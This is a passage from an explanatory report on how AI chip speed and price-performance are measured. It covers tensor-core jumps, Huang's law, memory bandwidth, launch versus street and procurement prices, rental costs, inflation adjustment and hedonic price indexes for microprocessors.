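Researchers disagree about how to handle the tensor-core jump. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) kept tensor and ordinary speeds in separate series. It had FP32 speeds for 45 AI chips but tensor FP16 speeds for only eight, too few to report a growth rate. Instead, it estimated that chips on average ran tensor FP16 about 8 times as fast as their own FP32, and 8-bit tensor arithmetic about 13 times as fast. For the H100, the factors were about 15 and 30.

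Del Sozzo and colleagues combine ordinary and tensor speeds, using the tensor speed whenever a chip has one. They argue that ordinary and tensor cores compete for area on the chip, so a designer can give up some of one to get more of the other. NVIDIA did this with the B300, which has very few FP64 cores. A trend in ordinary speed alone would make such a chip look like poor progress, even though NVIDIA had moved resources to where its customers wanted them. Epoch AI acknowledges a related problem, that FP32 price-performance is biased against chips specialized for AI.

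The main argument for separate series is that tensor cores can be added only once. If ordinary progress is 30% a year for ten years and a new kind of core multiplies speed by four partway through, the last chip will be about 55 times as fast as the first, or 49% faster each year on average. That rate describes the decade fairly, but a forecaster who extends it assumes another fourfold jump in the next one. In addition, tensor cores speed up only matrix arithmetic, so a program that does something else gains nothing from them.

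Pooling is the better choice for describing what AI developers have been able to buy. For forecasting, it seems safer to estimate the underlying growth and the jump separately and to state whether the forecast includes another jump. Tensor cores have kept improving since 2017, though, so not all of their contribution came in a single jump. Each A100 multiprocessor, for example, performs twice as many tensor operations per cycle as a V100 multiprocessor.

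### What is wrong with Huang's law?

Huang's law is the claim that GPU performance grows much faster than Moore's law predicts, which is a doubling about every two years. The magazine IEEE Spectrum named it after Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. In 2024, as IoT World Today reported, Huang said that AI computing power had grown 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on NVIDIA's 2016 chips to 20,000 trillion on its newest ones.

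The 2016 figure is the P100's speed in FP16. The 2024 figure is the B200's speed in FP4, with sparsity. The full ratio is 1,053, which breaks down roughly as follows:

- **Number format, 4×.** Going from 16 bits to 4 means halving the bits twice, and each halving doubles the speed.
- **Sparsity, 2×.** This applies only to matrices with the required pattern of zeros.
- **Everything else, about 132×.** This includes tensor cores, smaller transistors and more silicon.

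The B200 is two large dies that work as one GPU, so the remaining 132-fold gain is about 66-fold per die. Tensor cores ran about four times as fast as ordinary FP16 cores when NVIDIA introduced them. Dividing by four leaves a factor of about 16 for smaller transistors, larger dies and improvements to the tensor cores themselves.

A 1,053-fold gain over eight years equals growth of 139% a year. Without the format change and sparsity, the rate is 84% a year. Even 84% is probably too high an estimate of general progress, because it compares only two chips. The earlier chip came out just before tensor cores arrived, and the later one has twice as many dies.

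NVIDIA itself also attributes much of the performance gain to number formats. In the NVIDIA blog post *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt describes a talk by the company's chief scientist, Bill Dally, about a 1,000-fold gain over the preceding decade. Dally attributed a factor of 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions (including those for tensor cores), 2 to sparsity and only 2.5 to better manufacturing. A year later, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, attributing a factor of 32 to number formats and 2 to sparsity. On a logarithmic scale, number formats and sparsity together account for about half of the 5,000-fold gain.

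Dally attributes a factor of 32 to the move from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers, but the usual rule that speed doubles each time the number of bits halves would give only 8. The breakdown is therefore partly a matter of judgment. By Dally's accounting, number formats would probably explain more of the factor of 1,053 than the factor of 4 above. The slides label the chart's vertical axis as 8-bit speed, but the first chip's value is for FP32 and the last chip's is for FP4.

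Huang's 1,000-fold claim is accurate about the largest number on each specification sheet, but it fails as a basis for forecasting because the gains from shorter number formats will run out. A designer can halve a 4-bit format only twice before reaching a single bit, and few models are likely to work well at that length.

### Were 20 slow GPUs really errors?

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu deleted 20 correct FP16 speeds from Epoch AI's 2022 price-performance study. The speeds looked like mistakes because each was about one-sixtieth of the chip's FP32 speed, while every other GPU in the data was at least as fast in FP16 as in FP32.

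At least one popular gaming card, the GTX 1080, really was that slow. Smith (2016), in *The NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080 & GTX 1070 Founders Editions Review*, tested the card and found that it ran FP16 at one sixty-fourth of its FP32 speed, or about 138 billion operations a second, which NVIDIA confirmed. The card has one core capable of FP16 for every 128 ordinary FP32 cores, and that core handles two numbers at a time, which gives the ratio of 1 to 64. NVIDIA's P100, a data-center chip of the same generation, ran FP16 at twice its FP32 speed.

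Smith suspected that NVIDIA wanted to stop AI developers from buying cheap gaming cards instead of its expensive data-center products. A user wrote in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *INCREASE APPLICATION THROUGHPUT WITH FP16 AND INT8 SUPPORT* that the 1/64 rate applied to consumer cards across that generation. A forum post is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern in the data. A design decision would give many cards the same ratio, whereas typing errors would probably have produced a range of odd ones. Most of the deleted values were probably correct, though nobody else can check all 20 without the unpublished list.

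Keeping the values would also have caused problems. A GTX 1080 performs only 138 billion FP16 operations a second, but a program could avoid that limit by storing its numbers in 16 bits and calculating in FP32 at about 8.8 trillion. If the 20 GPUs were mostly from this generation, their low FP16 speeds would also have pulled down the early part of the FP16 series and exaggerated later growth. The deletion may therefore have improved the FP16 trend, even though the reason for it was probably wrong. It would be better to keep the original value in the record and use the higher of the FP16 and FP32 speeds in the analysis.

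### Memory capacity and bandwidth

Memory capacity determines how large a model fits on a chip. In a 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so a 40-gigabyte A100 can hold at most 20 billion parameters, with no room for anything else. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes and need at least nine of these chips. In an 8-bit format, five would be enough. Shorter formats therefore save memory as well as time, but FLOP/s figures don't reflect the memory savings.

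Memory bandwidth is the number of data connections between the chip and its memory, multiplied by the speed of each. GDDR, the memory on gaming cards, uses fewer but faster connections than high-bandwidth memory (HBM). NVIDIA's *GeForce GTX 1080 Now Available. Learn More In This Deep Dive* lists 256 connections at 10 billion bits a second each, or 320 gigabytes a second in total. The A100's HBM has 20 times as many connections, each about a quarter as fast, so it has almost five times the bandwidth.

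HBM is more expensive than GDDR, and at first it also had less capacity. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the first NVIDIA data-center chips with HBM, in 2016, had more than twice the bandwidth of the best earlier GDDR model but half the capacity (16 gigabytes against 32). That change would look like an improvement in a bandwidth trend but a decline in a capacity trend.

The A100's ratio of about 200 operations per byte fetched is part of a longer trend, shown in the table below for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity. The P100's speed and both B200 figures come from Dally's slides. The B200's speed is calculated as one-eighth of its sparse FP4 speed. The P100 and V100 bandwidths come from Tom's Hardware, and the H100 figures come from Epoch AI.

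| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 21 | 720 | 29 |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 900 | 139 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 1,555 | 201 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 3,300 | 300 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,500 | 8,000 | 313 |

Engineers call the widening gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth the "memory wall". The gap grew most with the V100, whose tensor cores greatly increased its arithmetic speed while its bandwidth rose by only a quarter. The ratio of speed to bandwidth hardly changed between the H100 and the B200.

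When a language model writes a reply to one user, for example, memory bandwidth limits its speed. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every parameter from memory. Suppose the model has 13 billion parameters in a 16-bit format and runs on one A100.

1. The parameters take up 26 gigabytes. At 1,555 gigabytes a second, reading them takes about 17 milliseconds.
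2. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 26 billion operations. At peak speed these take less than 0.1 milliseconds.
3. The chip therefore produces at most about 60 tokens a second, and its tensor cores are busy about 0.5% of the time.

A chip with ten times the A100's peak speed and the same bandwidth would be hardly any faster at this task. The operator can raise throughput by serving many users at once, since the chip then uses each parameter several times per read. On these figures, about 200 simultaneous users would keep the tensor cores fully occupied. In practice, the chip also has to read stored data for each user's conversation, so bandwidth can remain the limit. During training, by contrast, the chip processes many tokens together and performs far more operations per byte.

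Price-performance figures based on FLOP/s don't account for improvements in memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X*, a page from a chip research firm, the MI325X has the same peak FP8 speed as the MI300X. But AMD raised the memory from 192 to 256 gigabytes. If AMD charged more for the newer chip, its FLOP/s per dollar would fall, even though it might be the better purchase for running large models. The same problem arises with NVIDIA's H200, which has the same published speeds as the H100.

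Some models also need a different balance of speed and memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a fraction of the parameters, but the operator still has to keep all of them in memory. AMD points out in a paper on its 2026 chips that this changes the usual relationship between computation and bandwidth.

### What peak figures leave out

Large models run on many chips at once, so the connections between chips also limit speed. The H100's NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times as much as a standard PCIe slot. Gaming cards generally have much slower connections than data-center chips, so a card with excellent FLOP/s per dollar can still be a poor choice for training a large model.

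Performance also depends on software, which no field in the database covers. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) spent five months testing AMD's MI300X for *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*. On paper, the chip had a large advantage over NVIDIA's H100 and H200 in specifications and total cost, but they found that the specifications did not represent the performance a buyer could expect.

AMD has started to publish more realistic measures alongside peak speed. *Posts by Ben Sander*, on AMD's developer blog, describes two of them. "Max-achievable FLOPs" is the highest sustained speed engineers find after trying a range of matrix sizes. "Typical attained FLOPs", which Sander introduced in October 2026, is the average sustained speed on a fixed set of matrix multiplications chosen in advance. Both are measurements, so they include the effects of software and falling clock speeds, but they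 cover only matrix multiplication and leave out communication between chips.

Researchers still rely on peak speeds because they are available for chips of every year, and no AI benchmark covers the whole period since 2007. Using peak speeds distorts growth rates only if the share of peak speed that chips achieve changes over time. If chips always reached 40% of their peak, peak and achieved speed would grow at the same rate. Sander writes, however, that the gap between peak and max-achievable speed has widened on modern AI chips. If the achieved share fell from 50% to 35% over ten years, growth of 40% a year in peak speed per dollar would correspond to growth of about 35% a year in achieved speed per dollar.

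## What does a launch price measure?

Manufacturers publish the speeds of their AI chips, but often not their prices. A database's price field can therefore hold a manufacturer's suggested price, a shop's asking price, a share of the cost of a whole server, or an analyst's estimate of what large customers paid.

The highest of these figures for NVIDIA's B200 is more than seven times the lowest. The table uses estimates and reports collected in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its chip sales data.

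| Kind of price | Dollars per B200 |
|---|---|
| Production cost, estimated by Epoch AI | about 6,400 |
| Chip alone, according to Jensen Huang in March 2024 | 30,000–40,000 |
| Share of a 72-GPU rack, estimated by the bank HSBC | 36,000 |
| Share of a 72-GPU rack, estimated by SemiAnalysis | 44,000–49,000 |

The production cost covers the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. NVIDIA's price also has to cover engineers, software and profit. Gross margin is the share of the price left after subtracting production cost. At a gross margin of 75–80%, a chip that costs $6,400 to make would sell for about $26,000 to $32,000. The rack figures are higher because a rack also contains CPUs and networking equipment.

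Customers also pay different amounts for the same product. HSBC put the price of a rack with 72 of the newer GB300 GPUs at $3 million, but Apple, which buys relatively few AI chips, reportedly paid $3.7 million to $4 million. Large buyers can probably negotiate better terms, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same equipment.

### Suggested prices and street prices

Manufacturers of gaming cards announce a suggested retail price at launch, and databases usually record it. The street price is what shops and resellers charge. The two were especially far apart during the shortage of 2020 to 2022, when gamers and miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing for cards. Miners used GPUs to race each other to add entries to Ethereum's public ledger, and the winners earned coins.

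For *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, Wilson (2022) collected daily resale prices for four NVIDIA cards from June to September 2021. The prices came from StockX, a marketplace that sold only unused cards and received each one before shipping it to the buyer.

| Card | Suggested price at launch | Average StockX price | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | 1.5 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | 2.4 |
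| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | 2.2 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | 2.6 |

Someone who bought an RTX 3060 Ti at the average StockX price got only 39% of the speed per dollar that its launch price implies. The markups also changed the cards' relative prices. The RTX 3090 cost 3.8 times as much as the RTX 3060 Ti at suggested prices, but only 2.2 times as much on StockX. The StockX averages probably overstate what buyers paid overall, because they leave out people who bought a card in a shop at the suggested price.

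Wilson also tested whether mining drove the prices. Miners will pay up to what a card can earn, so the prices of cards with the most mining speed per dollar should follow the price of Ethereum most closely. Those cards were the RTX 3080 and the RTX 3060 Ti, and their prices rose by about 0.2% on average when Ethereum rose by 1% in a day. The other two cards showed no clear link. But daily changes in Ethereum's price explained less than 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price. Mining was one cause of the high prices, along with a worldwide semiconductor shortage and strong demand from gamers.

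Markups in 2025 were smaller but still large enough to matter. Burke, Williams and Thang (2025), of the hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus, found that current gaming cards in stock cost on average 27.8% more than their suggested prices in June and 10.7% more in November. Some of the drop may come from a change in method, because they collected prices from three retailers in June but only from Newegg in November. Their averages also give each listing equal weight, regardless of how many cards the shop had.

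Prices for a single model avoid some of these problems. Newegg listed the Sapphire Pulse, a version of AMD's RX 9070 XT, at $600 when it launched in March 2025, $800 in June and $650 in November. NVIDIA's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, had a suggested price of $2,000, but its four cheapest listings in November averaged $3,100. A database that lists it at $2,000 overstates its performance per dollar in November by 55%.

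Burke and colleagues expected prices to rise again in 2026 because memory chips were becoming scarce and expensive, partly due to demand from AI. They cited media reports that AMD had told its partners to expect a 10% increase across its graphics cards. There was also a rumor that NVIDIA would stop supplying memory with its gaming GPUs, so the companies that build the cards would have to buy it themselves, probably on worse terms. A card's launch price doesn't include increases like these, which come after launch.

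### Prices while cards are on sale

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured how much the choice between launch and street prices changes a long-run trend. Its *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) presents one series built from release prices and another built from "active" prices, the prices at which sellers offered cards over time.

The release series tracks the lowest launch price per unit of FP32 speed from 2007 to early 2020. As a check, the researchers offered a $20 bounty on Facebook to anyone who could find a card with a lower release price per unit of speed than the cheapest in their data, but nobody claimed it.

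The active series uses 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs from Passmark, a benchmarking website that appears to take its prices from Amazon, Newegg and eBay. Some of the lowest prices came from brief sales of one or two cards, so the researchers removed the cheapest 5% of observations in each ten-day period. They then took the lowest remaining price per unit of speed in each period and fitted an exponential trend to those minimums.

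| Measure of speed | Years for the price to fall tenfold, release prices | Years for the price to fall tenfold, active prices |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 12.5 | 17 |
| FP16 | 8 | 10 |
| FP16, including tensor cores | 4 | 4.5 |

The FP32 tenfold times mean that speed per dollar doubled about every 3.8 years with release prices and every 5.1 years with active prices. Different starting dates explain only part of this gap, since restricting the release data to 2011–2019 raised the tenfold time from 12.5 to 13.5 years. The cryptocurrency boom of 2017 explains little, since active prices through 2016 alone gave a tenfold time of 16 years.

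Active prices improved more slowly, even though old cards usually get cheaper, because discounts on old cards lower prices at the start of a series as well as at the end. At the beginning of 2011, the best active price was already somewhat lower than the best release price, so it had less room to fall.

AI Impacts preferred active prices because they are closer to what people paid. That seems right for someone buying a few cards. But the data contain no quantities, and the researchers did not know how well the prices matched what companies pay in bulk.

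### Data-center chips without an official price

NVIDIA typically announces no retail price for its best data-center GPUs. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the buyers are mainly companies and authorized distributors, which often negotiate bulk deals that may include custom features. The researchers call the release price of such a chip more of a theoretical notion than a published number. The DGX A100, a server with eight A100s, had a list price of $199,000 in 2020. Epoch AI suggests it may have been NVIDIA's last flagship AI product with a list price.

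Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs and dropped the rest from their analysis of speed per dollar. The missing prices do not seem random. Of the 55 GPUs with ordinary graphics memory, 41 (75%) had a price, compared with 27 (57%) of the 47 with high-bandwidth memory, which NVIDIA uses in its main AI chips. The per-dollar trend therefore gives less weight than the speed trend to the chips that matter most for AI.

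Missing prices also affected the separate trend for the fastest GPU of each year, which included only GPUs with a published price. The 2023 entry was therefore the H100 NVL, although a 94-gigabyte SXM version of the H100 was faster.

Epoch AI handles the problem by estimating one representative price for each chip from reported sales, executives' statements and the value of large orders. For example, analysts estimated that NVIDIA sold about 1 million H20s, a chip for the Chinese market, for over $12 billion in 2024, or about $12,000 each.

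The evidence is best for the H100 and its successor, the H200, which together make up most of NVIDIA's "Hopper" generation. Epoch AI compared several sources:

- Huang said that NVIDIA had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025, or $25,000 each. Both numbers look rounded.
- Epoch AI's own reading of NVIDIA's accounts puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, which would suggest an average closer to $30,000.
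- SemiAnalysis reported a price of $20,000 to $23,000 in September 2024, after a price cut.
- Other analysts put the price at $25,000 to $40,000 in early 2024, without making clear whether this included a share of the server.

From this evidence, Epoch AI chose a price range for each year and took its geometric mean, which is the square root of the low price times the high price. The range for 2023 was $27,000 to $35,000, with a geometric mean of about $30,700. The range for 2025 was $22,000 to $30,000, with a geometric mean of about $25,600. The 2024 and 2025 ranges are somewhat higher than those in recent press reports, partly because Epoch AI raised them to match NVIDIA's disclosed sales and partly because NVIDIA's revenue may include some server equipment. These estimates are closer to NVIDIA's average revenue per GPU than to the price any particular customer was quoted.

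Epoch AI's price-performance analysis assigns each chip a single price for as long as it is on sale, except for the H100 and H200. Later price cuts on the other chips therefore don't count as progress, even though they let customers buy more computing power per dollar.

### What do chips cost the companies that design their own?

Google and Amazon design AI chips mainly for their own data centers. They did not sell these chips until recently, so there was no sale price to record. Epoch AI instead uses procurement cost, the amount each company pays the partners that make its chips.

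Epoch AI estimates the price Google pays Broadcom for a TPU by adding Broadcom's profit to the estimated cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. One TPU v6e costs roughly $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and Broadcom's gross margin is probably between 50% and 65%, which gives a price of about $4,100. For Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' estimate of about $4,000.

NVIDIA's customers pay NVIDIA's margin on top of production cost, while Google pays no such margin on its own TPUs. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes the TPU and Trainium look better by comparison. In its scores for late 2025, where an H100 at its 2025 price equals 1, the TPU v6e gets 5.88 and NVIDIA's GB300 gets 2.33, so the TPU appears to offer about 2.5 times as much computing power per dollar.

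The margin that would close this gap is easy to calculate:

1. The scores are equal if the TPU's price rises by a factor of 5.88 / 2.33, or 2.52.
2. Epoch AI's sales data put the TPU v6e at $4,059, so the break-even price is about $10,200.
3. At that price Google's gross margin would be (10,200 − 4,059) / 10,200, or about 60%.

NVIDIA's gross margin on GPUs is about 75%. If Google charged the same margin, a TPU v6e would cost about $16,200 and its score would be 1.47, well below the GB300's. Either chip might therefore be cheaper per unit of speed for an outside buyer, depending on Google's margin.

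The break-even margin also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's scores use Total Processing Performance, which would be about 36% lower for the B300 if calculated from its 8-bit speed. If the GB300's score were reduced by the same percentage, it would fall to about 1.5 and the break-even margin would rise to about 74%, nearly the same as NVIDIA's margin. For work in 8-bit formats, the TPU might remain competitive even at NVIDIA's margin.

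Comparing both companies' chips at production cost similarly shows that most of the TPU's apparent advantage in these scores comes from the difference in margins rather than from a more efficient chip. The GB200, the version of the B200 sold in 72-GPU racks, scores 1.76 at a price of about $37,000. At the B200's production cost of $6,400, the GB200 would score about 10. The TPU v6e would score about 13.6 at about $1,750, the middle of its production cost range. The TPU's advantage over the GB200 therefore shrinks from 3.3-fold to between 1.3- and 1.5-fold, allowing for the GB200 being slightly faster than the B200.

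Procurement cost is still the better choice for estimating how much compute Google can afford, but it understates Google's costs because it leaves out what Google pays its own chip designers and the equipment around the chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), Google claims that its newer Ironwood TPU has a total cost of ownership about 44% lower than a GB200 server's. That saving is much smaller than the difference in chip prices, since Epoch AI's price for Ironwood, about $12,000, is 68% below its price for the GB200.

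Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers. Epoch AI plans to average what all customers pay, so the recorded price of a TPU may jump in 2026 even if the chip and its production cost stay the same. An analyst should treat such a jump as a break in the series.

### Does an A100 cost $15,000 or $12,000?

Epoch AI's hardware database lists the A100 at $15,000, but every A100 entry from 2022 and 2023 in Epoch AI's sales data has a cost of $12,000. The database price is for the chip's release in 2020 and excludes bulk discounts, while the sales figure is an estimate of what buyers paid two or three years later. By 2023, a single A100 cost around $10,000, according to a press report cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI used a range of $10,000 to $15,000, whose geometric mean is about $12,200. An A100's share of the DGX server's list price was much higher, at almost $25,000.

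The H100's price is $34,000 in Epoch AI's overview and $25,000 in the sales data. The next table shows how the choice of prices affects the calculated improvement from the A100 to the H100. It uses 16-bit tensor speeds and a gap of 2.4 years, from the A100's release in May 2020 to the first H100 shipments around October 2022.

| A100 price | H100 price | Gain in speed per dollar | Growth per year |
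|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 (hardware) | $34,000 (hardware) | 1.40× | 15% |
| $12,000 (sales) | $25,000 (sales) | 1.52× | 19% |
| $15,000 (hardware) | $25,000 (sales) | 1.90× | 30% |
| $12,000 (sales) | $34,000 (hardware) | 1.12× | 5% |

The two sources give similar rates if the analyst uses the same source for both chips. Mixing sources can give anything from 5% to 30% a year, even though all four prices come from the same organization. An analyst can easily make this mistake by filling gaps in one dataset with prices from another.

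A single wrong price affects estimated growth less over a longer period. Lowering the first chip's price from $15,000 to $12,000 cuts estimated annual growth by about 10 percentage points over 2.4 years, but by less than 2 points over 15 years. Discounts, like the share of peak speed that chips achieve, distort estimated growth only if they change over time. Suppose buyers paid the full list price in 2010 but got 30% off in 2025. If speed per list-price dollar grew by 30% a year, speed per dollar paid grew by about 33% a year.

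### Buying and renting

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour from cloud companies. The hourly price covers the chip, the server around it, networking, electricity, the building, staff and the cloud company's profit. It also covers the hours when nobody rents the chip.

A purchase price gives FLOP/s per dollar, while an hourly rental price gives FLOP per dollar. At a hypothetical $2 an hour for an A100, a dollar buys half an hour, or about 5.6e17 FLOP at peak speed.

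To compare this with buying, an analyst has to assume how long the chip will last and how much of the time it will be in use. An A100 with its share of server and networking equipment costs about $30,600, based on the $15,000 launch price and the markups from Cottier and colleagues. Epoch AI thinks a chip is likely to last three to six years. If the chip is always in use, the equipment costs $1.16 an hour over three years or $0.58 over six, before electricity, buildings and staff. If it is idle half the time, these figures double to $2.33 and $1.16, and renting at $2 an hour would be cheaper than owning a chip that lasts three years.

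Rental prices are useful for studying developers who need chips for weeks or months, such as a university group or a startup planning one training run. The purchase price, plus the cost of servers and networking, is more useful for studying companies that fill their own data centers and keep the chips busy for years. Purchase prices are also better for tracking progress in chips, because rents also cover the cost of electricity and buildings and can change quickly with demand.

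Rental prices have an advantage over launch prices because they can fall as a chip ages and because they exist for some chips that nobody could buy. Google has long rented TPUs to cloud customers at rates that include its margin, so comparing the hourly prices of TPUs and GPUs avoids setting Google's procurement cost against NVIDIA's sale price. The comparison is imperfect, since Google may accept a lower margin on TPUs to attract customers, and large customers may negotiate discounts on either chip.

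## How should prices be adjusted for inflation?

To turn nominal launch prices into real ones, analysts use a price index, a number that tracks the average price of a broad set of goods:

real price = nominal price × index in the base year / index in the year of sale

The base year is the year whose dollars the analyst wants to use.

### Converting two launch prices

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index (CPI) tracks what urban households pay for goods and services. It averaged 258.8 in 2020, 292.7 in 2022 and 313.7 in 2024, relative to a 1982–84 average of 100. The table uses these values to convert the A100 and H100 launch prices in Epoch AI's hardware database to 2024 dollars.

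| Chip | Launch price | Multiply by | Price in 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | $15,000 | 313.7 / 258.8 | $18,200 |
| H100 (2022) | $34,000 | 313.7 / 292.7 | $36,400 |

The conversion raises the A100's price by 21% but the H100's by only 7%, so the gain in 16-bit speed per dollar from the A100 to the H100 increases from 1.40-fold to 1.58-fold. Over the 2.4 years between their releases, the annual growth rate is then 21% instead of 15%.

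Inflation was unusually high in those years, so the effect is larger than normal. It also depends on whether the analyst uses annual or monthly index values. The CPI rose 13% between the two annual averages but 16% between May 2020 and October 2022, the months the chips became available. With monthly values, growth is about 22.5% a year.

If speed per nominal dollar grows at a rate g and prices in general rise at a rate i, then

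growth per real dollar = (1 + g)(1 + i) − 1

Epoch AI's growth rates for chips sold since 2023 are 45% in nominal dollars and 49% in real dollars, which implies inflation of about 2.8% a year. The gap between the rates is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% confidence interval for the real rate runs from 36% to 66%.

Inflation matters more when the trend is slow. For the fastest NVIDIA data-center GPU of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per nominal dollar grew by only 5.6% a year, a doubling time of 12.7 years. Consumer prices rose by about 2.5% a year over the same period, so bandwidth per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by about 8.2% a year, a doubling time of less than nine years.

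In an inflation-adjusted series, a chip can appear to improve even when its speed and nominal price haven't changed. Epoch AI assigns Amazon's Trainium2 the same nominal price in every quarter, but its performance per dollar, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, rises from 4.19 in early 2024 to 4.38 in late 2025. The rise is correct because, after inflation, a buyer who pays the same number of dollars gives up less of other goods.

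The H100's nominal price also fell, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which gives a buyer 15% more speed per nominal dollar. After adjusting for the rise of about 8% in consumer prices, the gain is 25%, from 0.80 to 1.00 in the real series.

Even moderate inflation can require a large adjustment over longer periods. Epoch AI calculates that, in 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and offers about 37 times the performance per dollar. Consumer prices rose by roughly 35% between the two launches, so in nominal dollars the GB300 costs about 7.4 times as much and offers about 27 times the performance per dollar.

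### Which index should an analyst use?

The main sources handle inflation differently. Epoch AI's hardware database lists nominal prices, which users must convert themselves. Our World in Data converts those prices to 2024 dollars using the annual average CPI. AI Impacts used 2019 dollars. Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal dollars, partly because government agencies and academic economists usually do so in studies of computer and chip prices. They add that readers can easily apply their preferred deflator.

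The choice of base year affects levels but not growth rates. Consumer prices rose by 23% from 2019 to 2024, so a chip has 23% more FLOP/s per 2019 dollar than per 2024 dollar. A chart that combines the AI Impacts and Our World in Data series without converting one of them would show a false drop.

Which index is best depends on the question.

| Index | Prices it covers | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
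| CPI | What households buy | What else could the money have bought? |
| GDP deflator | Everything the economy produces, including equipment and government services | How large is spending on chips relative to the economy? |
| Broad producer price index | What domestic producers receive for their output | Are chips getting cheaper relative to other products that businesses sell? |
| Quality-adjusted chip index | Chips of constant quality | How much computing did the money buy? |

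Our World in Data explains why it uses the CPI in a note that was written for its AI investment figures and also appears with its GPU data. It would have preferred an index of AI-specific prices, which would show how much AI equipment and services the investments bought, but no comprehensive one exists. It chose the CPI because that index reflects opportunity cost, meaning the other things the same money could have bought.

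The CPI is a reasonable default for anyone without a specific reason to use another index. It consists largely of things like rent and food, which makes it a slightly odd fit for a company that buys thousands of chips, but in practice the choice between broad indices hardly changes the result. Suppose speed per nominal dollar grows by 30% a year. Speed per real dollar then grows by 33.3% a year using an index that rises by 2.5% a year, and by 32.9% using one that rises by 2.2%. The choice of number format or launch price usually makes a much larger difference.

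The Bureau of Labor Statistics published no CPI figure for October 2025 because of the government shutdown. Epoch AI expresses prices in fourth-quarter 2025 dollars, so it had to average November and December alone. At 3% annual inflation, leaving out October raises the quarter's average by only about 0.1%. The gap matters more to someone who converts prices month by month, because there is no official index value for a chip released that October. The average of September and November is a sensible substitute.

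### Why not use a price index for chips?

Deflating chip prices by a chip price index may seem more precise than using the price of groceries, but it removes the improvement that the analyst is trying to measure. Suppose the price of a unit of computing speed falls by 30% a year. Speed per nominal dollar then grows by 43% a year. A chip index that adjusts correctly for quality also falls by 30% a year, so i in the formula above is −0.30:

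1.43 × 0.70 − 1 = 0

The growth disappears regardless of the true rate of progress. If the index misses some of the improvement in quality, it falls too slowly, and the part of the growth that remains reflects the index's flaws.

A chip price index is the right tool for converting spending into a quantity of computing. If a company spends $1 billion in each of two years and the index falls from 100 to 70, it buys 43% more computing in the second year. Dividing by the CPI would show only that the second $1 billion could have bought slightly less of other things.

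### How fast did microprocessor prices fall?

A good price index for chips is hard to construct. The best-documented dispute is about microprocessors, the central chips of personal computers. Estimates of how fast their prices fell around 2010–2013 range from about 3% to more than 40% a year.

For years, the official US price index was a matched-model index, which averages the price changes of products sold in both of two periods. Because each product is identical in both periods, differences in quality cannot affect the result. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) explains why this method can fail. Suppose a chip sells for $300, and its maker then introduces a chip that is 50% faster at the same price. If the old chip's price drops to $200 to compete, the index falls by a third, matching the fall in the price per unit of speed. If the old chip stays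 at $300, the index does not move, even though $300 now buys 50% more speed.

Intel, the dominant maker of desktop chips, switched between 2003 and 2006 from cutting a chip's price soon after introducing it to usually leaving the price unchanged. Every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with only about 10% of those introduced in 2012.

*Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) gives a typical example from later in the decade. Intel introduced the i5-6400 in 2015 at $182 and replaced it in 2017 with the i5-7400 at the same price. The new chip had an 11% higher base clock speed and the same number of cores, cache (fast memory on the chip) and power rating. A matched-model index would record no price change.

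A hedonic index avoids this problem by comparing different products and adjusting for their features. The simplest version is a regression on the prices of chips from two neighboring years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(performance) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and d measures how prices changed for chips of equal performance. The quality-adjusted price change is e^d − 1, so a d of −0.36 means a fall of about 30%. Researchers can build a price index by repeating the regression for each pair of years and linking the results. They can also add other features to the regression, such as memory or power use.

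Speed per dollar, the measure most AI studies use, amounts to a hedonic index with peak speed as the only feature and b fixed at 1, so a chip with twice the speed always counts as twice as valuable.

#### The case for a rapid decline

Byrne and colleagues collected Intel's list prices and measured performance with SPEC scores, which come from a standard set of test programs. They preferred prices from around each chip's introduction. Intel may have given unpublished discounts on older chips, and it probably sold fewer of them, but the price lists would show neither.

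Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* found that all the price indexes it compared fell by at least 39% a year from 2000 to 2004, when Intel still cut prices regularly. Afterward the indexes diverged. In the 2017 version of the paper, the authors' preferred index fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official one fell by 6%. After four years at these rates, a $100 chip would cost $11 by the preferred index and $78 by the official one.

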